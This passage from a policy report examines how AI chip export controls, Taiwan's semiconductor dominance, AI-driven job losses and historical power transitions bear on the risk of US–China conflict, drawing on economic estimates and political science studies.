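The controls reduce the country's annual supply until the fifth year, and its cumulative supply does not catch up until the seventh. If foreign chips also improved each year, the controls would hold the country back for longer. If its factories could not get the machines they need, it might never catch up.

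People who expect AI to transform military power within two or three years have a strong reason to support controls, even if they accept that the controls will eventually give China a better chip industry. The controls look worse to someone who agrees with Jeffrey Ding that the spread of AI through the economy matters most, because that contest may last decades. Smuggling makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the controls since 2022 have been leaky and tight ones might have slowed China more.

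### Restraint or provocation

One argument for export controls is that the alternatives may be worse. If Washington sold China unlimited chips, it would strengthen a rival it might later have to bargain with or fight. If it feared falling behind and could not slow China through trade, it might consider sabotage more seriously. Controls also constrain China's armed forces without killing anyone, and Washington can relax them if relations improve. The most restrictive American chip rules have not led to war, and the two governments have kept talking.

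Export controls that ease American fears of decline can create the same fears in Beijing. China's leaders also lose a reason for restraint as trade shrinks. If China no longer needs American chips, it will have less to lose in a crisis, which will weaken Washington's leverage.

The truce in Busan may have made matters worse. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that their rare-earth controls had forced Washington to suspend the affiliates rule, and that they should respond just as strongly to the next American control. American officials could conclude that their tariff threat had made Beijing negotiate. If each side believes its own pressure worked, both will start the next dispute with larger threats.

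China's retaliation suggests that the breadth of a control affects how strongly Beijing responds. China answered the original chip controls of 2022 with a trade complaint, but it answered the affiliates rule, which disrupted ordinary purchases by thousands of companies, with restrictions that could have halted factories around the world. This comparison is imperfect because China's licensing system was much less developed in 2022, and it may have lacked the means to do more. Still, a narrow control on the most powerful chips and the machines that make them would keep most of the military benefit while giving Beijing less evidence of a campaign against its whole economy. Stable terms would also help, because Chinese companies can plan around a lasting ban, and their government has less reason to see it as the first step toward a wider cut-off than if Washington lifts the ban for a share of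 the revenue and then restores it.

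## Taiwan's chip factories as a flashpoint

Most of the AI chips whose export Washington restricts are made in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them to designs from Nvidia and other companies. A war over Taiwan would therefore interrupt AI development in the United States and many other countries. Analysts disagree about whether this makes war more or less likely.

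### How much the world depends on Taiwan

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chip production range from about 60% to 97%, largely because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan has 62% of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing. In 2023, the consultancy TrendForce counted a wider range of chips, including types then almost a decade old. It put Taiwan's share at 68%, the United States' at 12%, South Korea's at 11% and China's at 8%, according to Semiconductor Digest.

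Most estimates put Taiwan's share of high-end chip production near 90%. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said 97% in January 2026, which Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* calls a slight overstatement. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), TSMC makes about 90% of the main processors in AI chips, mostly with a family of manufacturing processes that probably only two or three plants can run.

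Taiwan's lead in chipmaking now comes from the scale of its production rather than from technology that nobody else has. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did. But TSMC makes far more chips for other companies. Its sales in 2025 were $122.5 billion, almost ten times Samsung's $12.6 billion in the same business, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026).

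Plants abroad have so far reduced this dependence only a little. TSMC has raised its planned American investment to $265 billion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*). Its first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips and already adds to profits (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and a plant in Japan should follow in 2028. But *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, also reports that over the next few years the company will build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan and only five or six elsewhere.

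Chips made in Arizona may still depend on Taiwan. Nvidia's first American-made AI chip, which the company celebrated in October 2025, had to go to a factory in Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects it to other chips. I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* reports that TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030. A newer TrendForce forecast, reported in SemiMedia, puts the U.S. share at about 28% by then.

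Plants in mainland China have reduced reliance on Taiwan the least. TSMC's factory in Nanjing makes 16-nanometre and older chips, several generations behind those in the best AI systems. The Chinese company SMIC makes more advanced chips than these for Huawei, but it lacks the best chip-printing machines.

### What a war or blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics modelled several scenarios for Taiwan. In an older, confidential study that Mickle describes, the consultancy McKinsey examined what would happen if the world lost Taiwan's chips. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a German Marshall Fund collection, cites the research firm Rhodium's estimate of the cost of a limited conflict.

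| Case | Estimate by | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China war, first year | Bloomberg Economics | −9.6% of GDP, about $10.6 trillion | −11% | −6.6% |
| Blockade lasting a year | Bloomberg Economics | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% |
| More tension but no major crisis | Bloomberg Economics | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips | McKinsey, in Mickle | no figure | −16% | −11% |
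| Limited conflict | Rhodium, in Greitens and colleagues | at least $2–3 trillion | no figure | no figure |

Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would cut Taiwan's GDP by 40%. South Korea's GDP would fall by 23% and Japan's by nearly 15%, because both countries are close to the fighting and their electronics industries need Taiwanese parts.

The model assumes that factories cut output in line with their supply of chips. In a war, makers of advanced electronics outside China would lose 75% of their output, and other chip-using industries would lose 65%. These industries produce 5.3% of the world's output, so even if all of them lost 75% of their output, the direct loss would be about 4% of world GDP. More than half of the 9.6% loss therefore comes from other effects, such as lost trade, blocked shipping and falling share prices. A war would still be extremely expensive even if Taiwan made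 far fewer chips.

These figures are imprecise. McKinsey counted only the lost chips and still found larger losses than Bloomberg Economics found for a whole war. Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither power attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons, and leaves out any Chinese ban on mineral exports. Stockpiles could reduce the losses for a while, but Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that chips are harder to stockpile or replace than oil, since a company that changes its chips may have to rewrite its software and get its product certified again.

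### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it from attack. China would hold back because it needs the chips, and the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them too. The idea assumes that Chinese leaders weigh economic losses heavily and expect a war to stop the factories. It also assumes that American leaders would risk war with a nuclear power over chip supplies.

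American statements support the claim that the United States needs Taiwan's chips. Bessent said that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its factories would be "an economic apocalypse". Taiwan's government encourages this view. In September 2026 President William Lai called Taiwan's chip industry a trusted partner that keeps its promises to supply the world, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026). But the United States could need Taiwan's chips without promising to defend it. Donald Trump has said that Taiwan should pay for its protection, and a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that he keeps insisting Taiwan "stole our chip industry".

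The claim about Chinese restraint is harder to test. When White House officials briefed chip executives on the danger in 2021, the executives asked why Xi Jinping would take Taiwan if it would damage China's economy. A few months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told them that governments do seize territory at great economic cost. But Russia's leaders may have expected a quick victory and mild sanctions, so the invasion doesn't show that they would have accepted the losses they suffered.

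In their chapter for Greitens and colleagues, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest argue that Beijing would start a major war only if it was so committed that economic costs came second. In a limited operation, such as a quarantine that stops ships for inspection, Beijing would want to send a political signal and then resume normal trade. Exports are 20% of China's GDP and support about 13% of its jobs, so a long confrontation would hurt it badly. On this account, economic dependence deters a long quarantine more than it deters an invasion, and chips are only part of that dependence.

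### The factories as a prize

Others argue that the factories make Taiwan more attractive to conquer, because whoever controls them controls the supply of AI chips. Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-backed research centre in Beijing, said in 2022 that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Each gave the other side a reason to think a war would be partly about TSMC, although neither was speaking for a government.

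China is unlikely to be able to capture the factories and keep them running after an invasion, although the argument assumes it could. TSMC's main base in Hsinchu is next to the beaches best suited to a landing, and Bloomberg Economics says the plants might be damaged. They also need foreign machines, chemicals and software, as well as thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate.

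The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes how China might gain control of TSMC without invading Taiwan. In this scenario, China obstructs traffic to the island until TSMC's market value drops from $700 billion to $300 billion, then backs an offer for 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion. Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's air and sea traffic once the sale goes through. Washington would find it harder to fire the first shot over such pressure than to resist an invasion. But it could still stop supplying the plants, and Bloomberg Economics thinks it might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the industry. The factories would then gradually fall behind.

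### Less to lose

If American rules already keep the best AI chips from China, China would lose less from a shutdown of Taiwan's chip factories. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that as Beijing feels more at risk, it could take drastic steps to "level the playing field". In the extreme case, it would stop the factories so that the United States lost its supply too.

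In an example with invented numbers, the United States has 20 units of AI computing power and adds 10 a year, nine of them from Taiwan. China has four and adds two a year, including half a unit from Taiwan. In peacetime the American lead stays at five to one. If Taiwan's factories stop, the United States adds one unit a year and China adds 1.5, so after three years the lead falls to 2.7 to one. China would still be behind, even though the example favors China by assuming that Chinese chip factories keep running normally.

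The argument also assumes that Beijing cares mainly about AI and puts its position relative to the United States above its own prosperity. The export controls cover only some chips, and Xiaomi, Oppo and other Chinese phone makers still depend on processors that TSMC makes. McKinsey and Bloomberg Economics expect China to lose a larger share of its output than the United States. No Chinese leader seems to have threatened the factories over AI. The argument would be stronger if China could make nearly all its non-AI chips at home but remained well behind in AI.

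One argument for letting China buy some advanced chips is that it would then keep a stake in Taiwan's peace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes such sales. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes his warning that they have "incredible national security implications".

### What the Arizona plants look like from three capitals

Some people in Taipei fear that the United States will abandon Taiwan once it can make its own chips. Vivek Ramaswamy gave them good reason in 2023 when, as a presidential candidate, he said America should defend Taiwan until America achieved semiconductor independence, which he expected by 2028. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing in the United States. Taiwan's government has responded by supporting TSMC's expansion abroad while promising to keep its best technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced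 technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Haver Analytics argues that the foreign plants strengthen Taiwan's position because research and the most advanced know-how stay on the island.

In Beijing, the same plants can look like American preparation for war, since a country with its own chip supply could fight for longer. Lutnick's case for moving production partly supports this reading, because he asked in 2025 how the United States could protect Taiwan if it had to get its chips from there. Chinese officials have publicly stressed a different complaint, accusing Taiwan's government that year of giving away the island's chip industry in return for American support.

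US officials mostly describe TSMC's foreign plants as insurance, and the company's spending fits that description best. TSMC expects the plants to lower its gross profit margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years. On this year's expected sales of about $176 billion, that would be $5–7 billion a year, which is high but affordable. A country preparing to abandon Taiwan soon would need the foreign plants to replace the Taiwanese ones, but the Stimson Center thinks matching Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and engineers in the United States would probably take decades.

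Some Americans worry that Taiwan's chip factories will draw the United States into a war. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) argues that TSMC's investment may come to look like a large bribe for American protection, and that guarding factories in Taiwan cannot justify military intervention. If Goldstein's view prevailed, Taipei would not get the protection it had paid for.

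The new chip plants in Arizona could also lead Beijing to act against Taiwan later or sooner, depending on what Chinese leaders believe. If they think the US Navy would join a war because America depends on Taiwan's chips, they have a reason to wait until the Arizona plants reduce that dependence. If they see Taiwan's factories as leverage over Washington, they have a reason to act before the new plants weaken it. Their public statements don't show which view they hold.

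### Sovereignty and domestic politics

Many specialists on China think that chips have little to do with its Taiwan policy, and the history supports them. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, decades before TSMC opened in 1987. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s and fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996, when TSMC was still well behind the leading chipmakers. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which does not mention technology, allows force if Taiwan secedes, if a major event would lead to secession, or if the chances of peaceful unification run out.

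Chinese leaders call unification a "historical mission", and according to Bloomberg Economics, every leader since Mao Zedong has tied the Communist Party's legitimacy to it. In the introduction to the collection by Greitens and colleagues, Bonnie Glaser writes that Xi would probably use force if he thought Taipei was separating permanently with American support, even if he expected heavy casualties. Trump reportedly told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Xi breathed heavily when he and Trump discussed Taiwan, which is slight evidence of how much the issue matters to him.

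Chinese leaders would probably talk about sovereignty whatever their motives, so the timing of Chinese pressure is better evidence of those motives than speeches are. A Bloomberg Economics index of Chinese military activity and official rhetoric peaked around August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. The first broad chip controls came two months later. The index rose again after Lai took office in 2024. Both increases followed political events that Beijing saw as steps towards independence.

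This is strong evidence of why Beijing wants Taiwan, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would risk to get it. Chips affect that risk because they influence whether the United States would fight and how much a war would harm everyone. They could also lead to misreading, because an American official who thinks Beijing mainly wants TSMC may expect the danger to fade as production moves to Arizona, and may pay too little attention to a visit to Taipei or a change to Taiwan's constitution that Beijing would treat as a reason for war.

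## Economic disruption at home and pressure for conflict abroad

RAND researchers identify economic upheaval at home as one of six ways AI could lead to war. It can also cause conflict short of war. Displaced workers may vote for protection from imports, and companies that depend on AI spending may encourage fear of a rival country.

### Jobs and incomes at the end of 2026

American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, the most for any November since 2022, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), citing the same count, reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts and for 142,393, or 21%, of those announced since January. Technology companies no longer dominate the cuts. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply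 workforce by 20–30% by 2030.

These numbers are small for an economy where employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The cuts blamed on AI come to less than 1% of the year's total, and unemployment was only 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Some employers may also blame AI because investors prefer that explanation to weak sales. But the count misses companies that hire fewer graduates, and CFi.CN notes that studies find larger effects on people early in their careers.

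Some forecasts are far worse. In May 2025, Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American data show no job losses on that scale yet, but the forecast period runs to 2030.

Incomes have changed more clearly than employment. Workers received 52.7% of the output of American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares the recent figures with 63.9% in early 2000. That number comes from a 2017 release, and the bureau has since revised its data, so the actual fall may be somewhat larger or smaller than 11 points. On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of all domestic income, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929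 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Over the past year, output per hour rose 2.4% while real hourly pay rose 0.7%. If the prices businesses charge rose as fast as consumer prices, that gap would by itself lower labour's share by about 0.9 percentage points a year.

AI probably explains little of the decline in workers' share of income so far. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks the productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment, and thinks AI's main effect so far has been to concentrate profits in fewer companies. Voters may still blame AI, because their pay is hardly growing while AI's owners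 get rich.

Growth also depends on AI investment, though less than the spending totals suggest. According to the think tank Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about 2% of American GDP. But Roytburg reports net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server counts as investment and is then subtracted as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. A collapse in AI spending would hurt builders, shareholders and the factories that supply data centres, but part of the loss would fall on Asian manufacturers.

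In China, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, about a ninth as much per year as the average of the four American companies. China also has different economic problems. In August 2025, 18.9% of its urban 16-to-24-year-olds outside education were unemployed, the highest rate since the government changed how it measures youth unemployment in 2023. Economists mostly blame the property slump and weak consumer spending. Households' disposable income was only about 43% of GDP in 2024, against about three-quarters in the United States, although the survey behind the Chinese figure probably misses much of what the rich earn. Since Chinese households cannot buy enough of what the country's factories make, the factories export the rest. The resulting trade surplus, almost $1.2 trillion in 2025, adds to the pressure on workers in other countries.

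### Foreign quarrels as a distraction

The theory of diversionary war holds that leaders in trouble at home start disputes abroad to unite the public behind them. The usual example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. On 30 March trade unions led a large protest in Buenos Aires against the military junta. Three days later the junta invaded the islands, and crowds cheered the invasion. Argentina lost the war and the junta fell.

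Even this example is disputed. The political scientist Taylor Fravel examined Argentina's invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, two cases that should fit the theory well, and concluded in 2010 that the territorial disputes explained the decisions better than domestic unrest did.

Statistical studies have also reached mixed results. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job (1986) found that American presidents' decisions to use force depended heavily on domestic conditions, but James Meernik and Peter Waterman (1996) found hardly any link. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans (2003) found that leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997) suggested a possible reason, which is that rivals avoid provoking a leader who would welcome a quarrel. If so, leaders could want a conflict for domestic reasons and there would still be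 little sign of it in the data. The political rewards of a crisis are also usually small. John Oneal and Anna Lillian Bryan found that 41 foreign crises between 1950 and 1985 raised the American president's approval by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

In an example with invented numbers, a leader has an 80% chance of staying in office after winning a confrontation and a 10% chance after losing one. If the chance of winning is 30%, a confrontation gives the leader a 31% chance of staying in office (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), so it would tempt only a leader whose chances are otherwise lower than that. Against a rival strong enough to cut the chance of winning to 10%, it would help only a leader whose chances are otherwise below 17%. Leaders looking for a distraction should therefore prefer weak opponents, which makes the United States and China poor choices for each other. Imposing a tariff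 or banning an app is a much safer way for a leader to look tough.

China's record gives little support to some American commentators' fear that Xi Jinping would attack Taiwan to distract people from a weak economy. In 2005 Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949 and found that it had offered compromises in 17, mostly when its leaders felt insecure at home and wanted their neighbours' help. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, for example, Beijing settled much of its border with the Soviet Union. The record is less reassuring about Taiwan, because Beijing has never treated the island as something it could bargain away.

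### Displaced workers and protection from imports

The best evidence on how job losses change politics comes from the growth of Chinese imports. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) compared American local labour markets by how much Chinese competition their industries faced. To separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries. They found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade cut the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. By their estimate, Chinese competition caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. In 2016, with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they put the total loss at 2.0–2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including losses at suppliers and local businesses.

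In 2020 Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi reported that counties more exposed to Chinese imports had shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. In congressional elections, exposed counties with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The four economists also calculated that if Chinese import competition had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency. The calculation assumes nothing else about the campaign would have changed, but it shows how a moderate local effect can decide a close election.

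James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall (2015) found that members of Congress from districts hit harder by import competition voted for more protection on trade bills, while their votes on other subjects hardly changed. This is evidence that import competition leads to tariffs, but it gives little reason to think that displaced workers want war.

Job losses from Chinese imports averaged 170,000 to 200,000 a year. The job cuts that employers have announced and blamed on AI are already approaching that number. However, these are gross cuts, some of which may never happen, while the estimate for Chinese imports is a net loss. A bigger difference is that workers who lose jobs to AI typically lose them to software from American companies, so protection from imports would not bring the jobs back.

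People may demand protection from imports even when new technology is what eliminates their jobs. In a survey experiment published in 2020, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik told Americans about layoffs at a factory, varied the cause, and asked what the government should do. Support for import protection was strongest when the cause was trade, but it also rose when the cause was new technology. Nicole Wu also found, in a 2016 election survey, that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements.

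Both studies predate today's AI, and attitudes could now be different. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, found that workers felt most threatened by AI in the occupations where early evidence suggests automation might occur, which suggests that people can identify the technology as the cause. But in Denmark and especially India, people who actively used AI at work felt more personally threatened by it and worried less about its effects on society. Workers who fear for their own jobs may therefore not join a broad movement against AI.

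The places affected are also different. Chinese imports hit small manufacturing towns, but in Blumenfeld's count, technology companies made 26% of this year's announced cuts and California accounted for 20%. Software workers in San Francisco have less to gain from a tariff than furniture makers in North Carolina did, and they may prefer taxes on AI companies or limits on layoffs.

Politicians may still choose tariffs, because tariffs can win votes without saving jobs. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck (2024) studied Donald Trump's 2018 and 2019 tariffs. They found that employment did not rise in the protected industries and that foreign retaliation caused clear job losses, mainly in farming. Yet voters in the protected areas became more likely to support Trump in 2020. If the same pattern holds for job losses caused by AI, a government could keep raising tariffs for years while those losses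 continued.

### Companies that gain from a foreign threat

Some companies have an interest in giving worried voters someone foreign to blame. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of political funds that promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). Two months later Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described an offshoot, Build American AI, which planned to advertise for federal rather than state regulation. WIRED later reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reported that the suggested topics included risks to American jobs.

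The argument is older than these groups. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that regulating facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz argued that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the incentive in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it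 done".

Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two research organisations that, according to the article, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China, so it has a stake in the story. The lobbying is well documented, but its effect on policy is harder to establish. Hillier (2026), in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, puts federal lobbying spending by eight of the largest technology companies at $71 million in 2025, but that figure covers every issue they lobbied on. American officials also had their own reasons to worry about China, including its military growth.

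Companies also disagree about what the rivalry requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and Jensen Huang lobbied Trump personally and persuaded him to drop the ban on the H20 chip, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Huang also appealed to the rivalry, arguing that America is better off if China depends on American chips. Chinese companies have similar incentives, since Huawei sells more chips when Beijing regards Nvidia's as a security risk.

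Talk of a foreign threat can also distort how Americans see one another. Several wealthy technology investors believe China pays local activists to oppose data centres, although WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* finds a lack of evidence for this. The belief makes people who object to higher electricity bills look like Chinese agents, and it makes China seem more active than it is.

### Domestic measures that look hostile from abroad

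Foreign governments hear the arguments that politicians and companies make to win votes or contracts at home. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained to Sacks about the opening line of the plan *Winning the Race*, which says the United States is racing for global dominance. Much of the plan was about removing regulations and building infrastructure at home, but that line made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case.

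Subsidies are just as easy to misread. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion for chip factories, and its supporters promised jobs in their own states. It also barred recipients from greatly expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, partly because talk of China helped win votes in Congress. A Chinese reader had to judge how much of the law was industrial policy and how much was containment, which even its supporters in Congress disagreed about. Harvard Law School (2026) hosted a talk about how American states had earlier competed for technology companies through tax breaks and deregulation, with no foreign rival involved.

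Americans can make the same mistake about China. Its provinces compete to attract AI companies and data centres because local officials want investment and promotion. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. An American analyst who counts the resulting data centres may conclude that they all belong to one national plan, although some exist because neighbouring provinces each wanted their own.

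Recognizing that another government is acting for domestic reasons does not always make a dispute easier to settle. A government can trade away a tariff it imposed as a bargaining chip, but it will struggle to give up one that its voters think protects their jobs. The other government may then retaliate to make the tariff harder to keep, even though it knows the tariff was not designed to hurt it.

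### Prosperity, reform and repression

AI may also make conflict less likely by making people richer. Rendall and colleagues note that economic growth could ease tensions, encourage political liberalisation and largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. These effects depend on who gets the gains. In the 1990s a few American companies profited first from computers, but cheaper software soon spread the benefits and wages then rose. Daco sees no guarantee that the gains from AI will spread on the same timetable.

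Amy Oakes argues in *Diversionary War* (2012) that governments facing unrest can choose reform, repression or conflict abroad, and that those without the resources for reform or repression are the most likely to choose conflict. Neither the United States nor China lacks those resources. If AI put two million Americans out of work and Washington paid each of them $60,000 for a year, the cost would be $120 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP. By Crosby's figures, annualized corporate profits rose by more than three times that amount in the second quarter of 2026.

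A government may not compensate people for economic losses even when it can afford to. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, household income fell by $549 per adult, while government transfers rose by only $58 per person. The US government could easily have afforded larger transfers, which might have prevented some of the anger that later led to tariffs.

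China has so far combined some protection for workers with tight control of dissent. In December 2025 labour authorities in Beijing publicised a ruling that a company could not dismiss an employee just because AI had taken over the job. The state also censors complaints and arrests organisers of independent unions. AI makes the surveillance behind this control cheaper, so Chinese leaders facing mass layoffs would have less need of a foreign enemy to stay in power.

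## What earlier shifts in power show

Long before AI, governments had to decide how to respond to fast-growing rivals. The best-known attempt to learn from their record is by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. Allison calls the danger of war in such cases "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which Allison's project compiled, lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Political leaders use the phrase too. Lesley Kennedy recounts for History.com that Xi Jinping asked Trump in Beijing in 2026 whether their countries could transcend the trap.

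### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

Taken at face value, Allison's count implies a 75% chance of war between the United States and China. His team looked for every case since 1500 in which standard histories describe a major rising power challenging a ruling one, and counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* argues that a complete list avoids the usual selection problems, but concedes that scholars do not agree on how to measure national power.

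Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that without such a measure, nobody can tell which cases belong on the list. The list includes Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, for example, but not the United States replacing France in Southeast Asia. Allison's team also chose states that already saw each other as rivals. Hanania compares this to predicting how often any two strong people will fight by watching the most aggressive people in a bar.

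The project's website lists 14 more candidates, seven of which ended in war, which would bring the count to 19 wars in 30 cases. If war and peace were equally likely, at least 12 wars in 16 cases would occur about 4% of the time, and at least 19 in 30 about 10% of the time. The longer list is therefore weaker evidence that war is more likely than peace. Hanania also finds that only one of the seven cases since 1950 led to war.

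Graduate students and faculty at New York University's Graduate School of Arts and Science repeated Allison's count of how often shifts in power led to war. After leaving out rivalries that were mainly dynastic or religious, they counted 12 wars in 18 cases. They found no direct war in the most recent period, but that period has only two cases. They also object to using war as the only outcome, and would rather measure the quality of relations between the two states. Under Allison's method, an AI-driven shift in power that led to ten years of sanctions and sabotage, but no war, would count as peaceful.

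Historians and political scientists have questioned individual cases too. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) collects reviews of political scientist Steve Chan's critical book on the trap. One reviewer, Jack Levy, thinks Allison wrongly treats the First World War as mainly a contest between Britain and Germany, when German leaders feared Russia more.

Allison accepts that 16 cases are too few to establish statistical laws and says the aim was to explore a phenomenon. But Hanania quotes an article in which Allison wrote that, judging by the record, "war is more likely than not". The cases cannot support that forecast if they are only meant for exploration.

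### What statistical tests find

Political scientists were testing similar ideas decades before Allison. Power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski set out in 1958, predicts war when a rising state that is dissatisfied with the existing order becomes as powerful as the dominant state. Researchers usually treat the two as equal once the challenger has 80% of the dominant state's power. In this theory the challenger normally starts the war, whereas in Fearon's commitment problem the declining state has the motive to attack.

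The theory's supporters have disagreed about when a challenger is likely to attack. Organski first expected it to attack before overtaking the leader, although it would be stronger if it waited. Organski and Jacek Kugler later found that challengers attacked after overtaking, and a book by Ronald Tammen and others (2000) reported that the risk of war rises before the challenger overtakes the leader and falls afterwards. Levy considers the question unresolved. Researchers also struggle to measure a state's dissatisfaction, and have tried indirect indicators such as its alliances and borrowing costs.

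The central claim has some support. J. Patrick Rhamey, another reviewer in the collection by DiCicco and colleagues, says that tests consistently find war more likely between states of similar power. Efird's *From war to integration* also reports support from two centuries of data. But according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), scholars still disagree about whether equal or very unequal power is more likely to set off armed disputes.

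Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson came closer to testing the commitment problem in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future strength, because leaders who attack preventively act on expectations. States forecast to become stronger were more likely to be attacked. The forecasts only approximate what leaders believed, and with AI the two could differ a lot. Rhamey cites a study by Douglas Lemke that found dominant states unlikely to attack first. Both findings can be right, because an expected rise could, for example, double the yearly risk of war from 0.1% to 0.2% and still leave war very unlikely.

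Sample (2018), in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction*, studied pairs of states between 1950 and 2001 and found that growing wealth tends to make a rising state more satisfied, while conflict over territory tends to make it less satisfied. If this holds for AI, China could become more satisfied as AI makes it richer, but the dispute over Taiwan would reduce that effect.

Such tests compare many pairs of states, so they show little about what any one government knew or believed. Individual cases show in more detail how fast power shifted, how well governments measured the shift, how they read each other's intentions, and what finally led to war or peace.

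### Britain, Germany and the dreadnought

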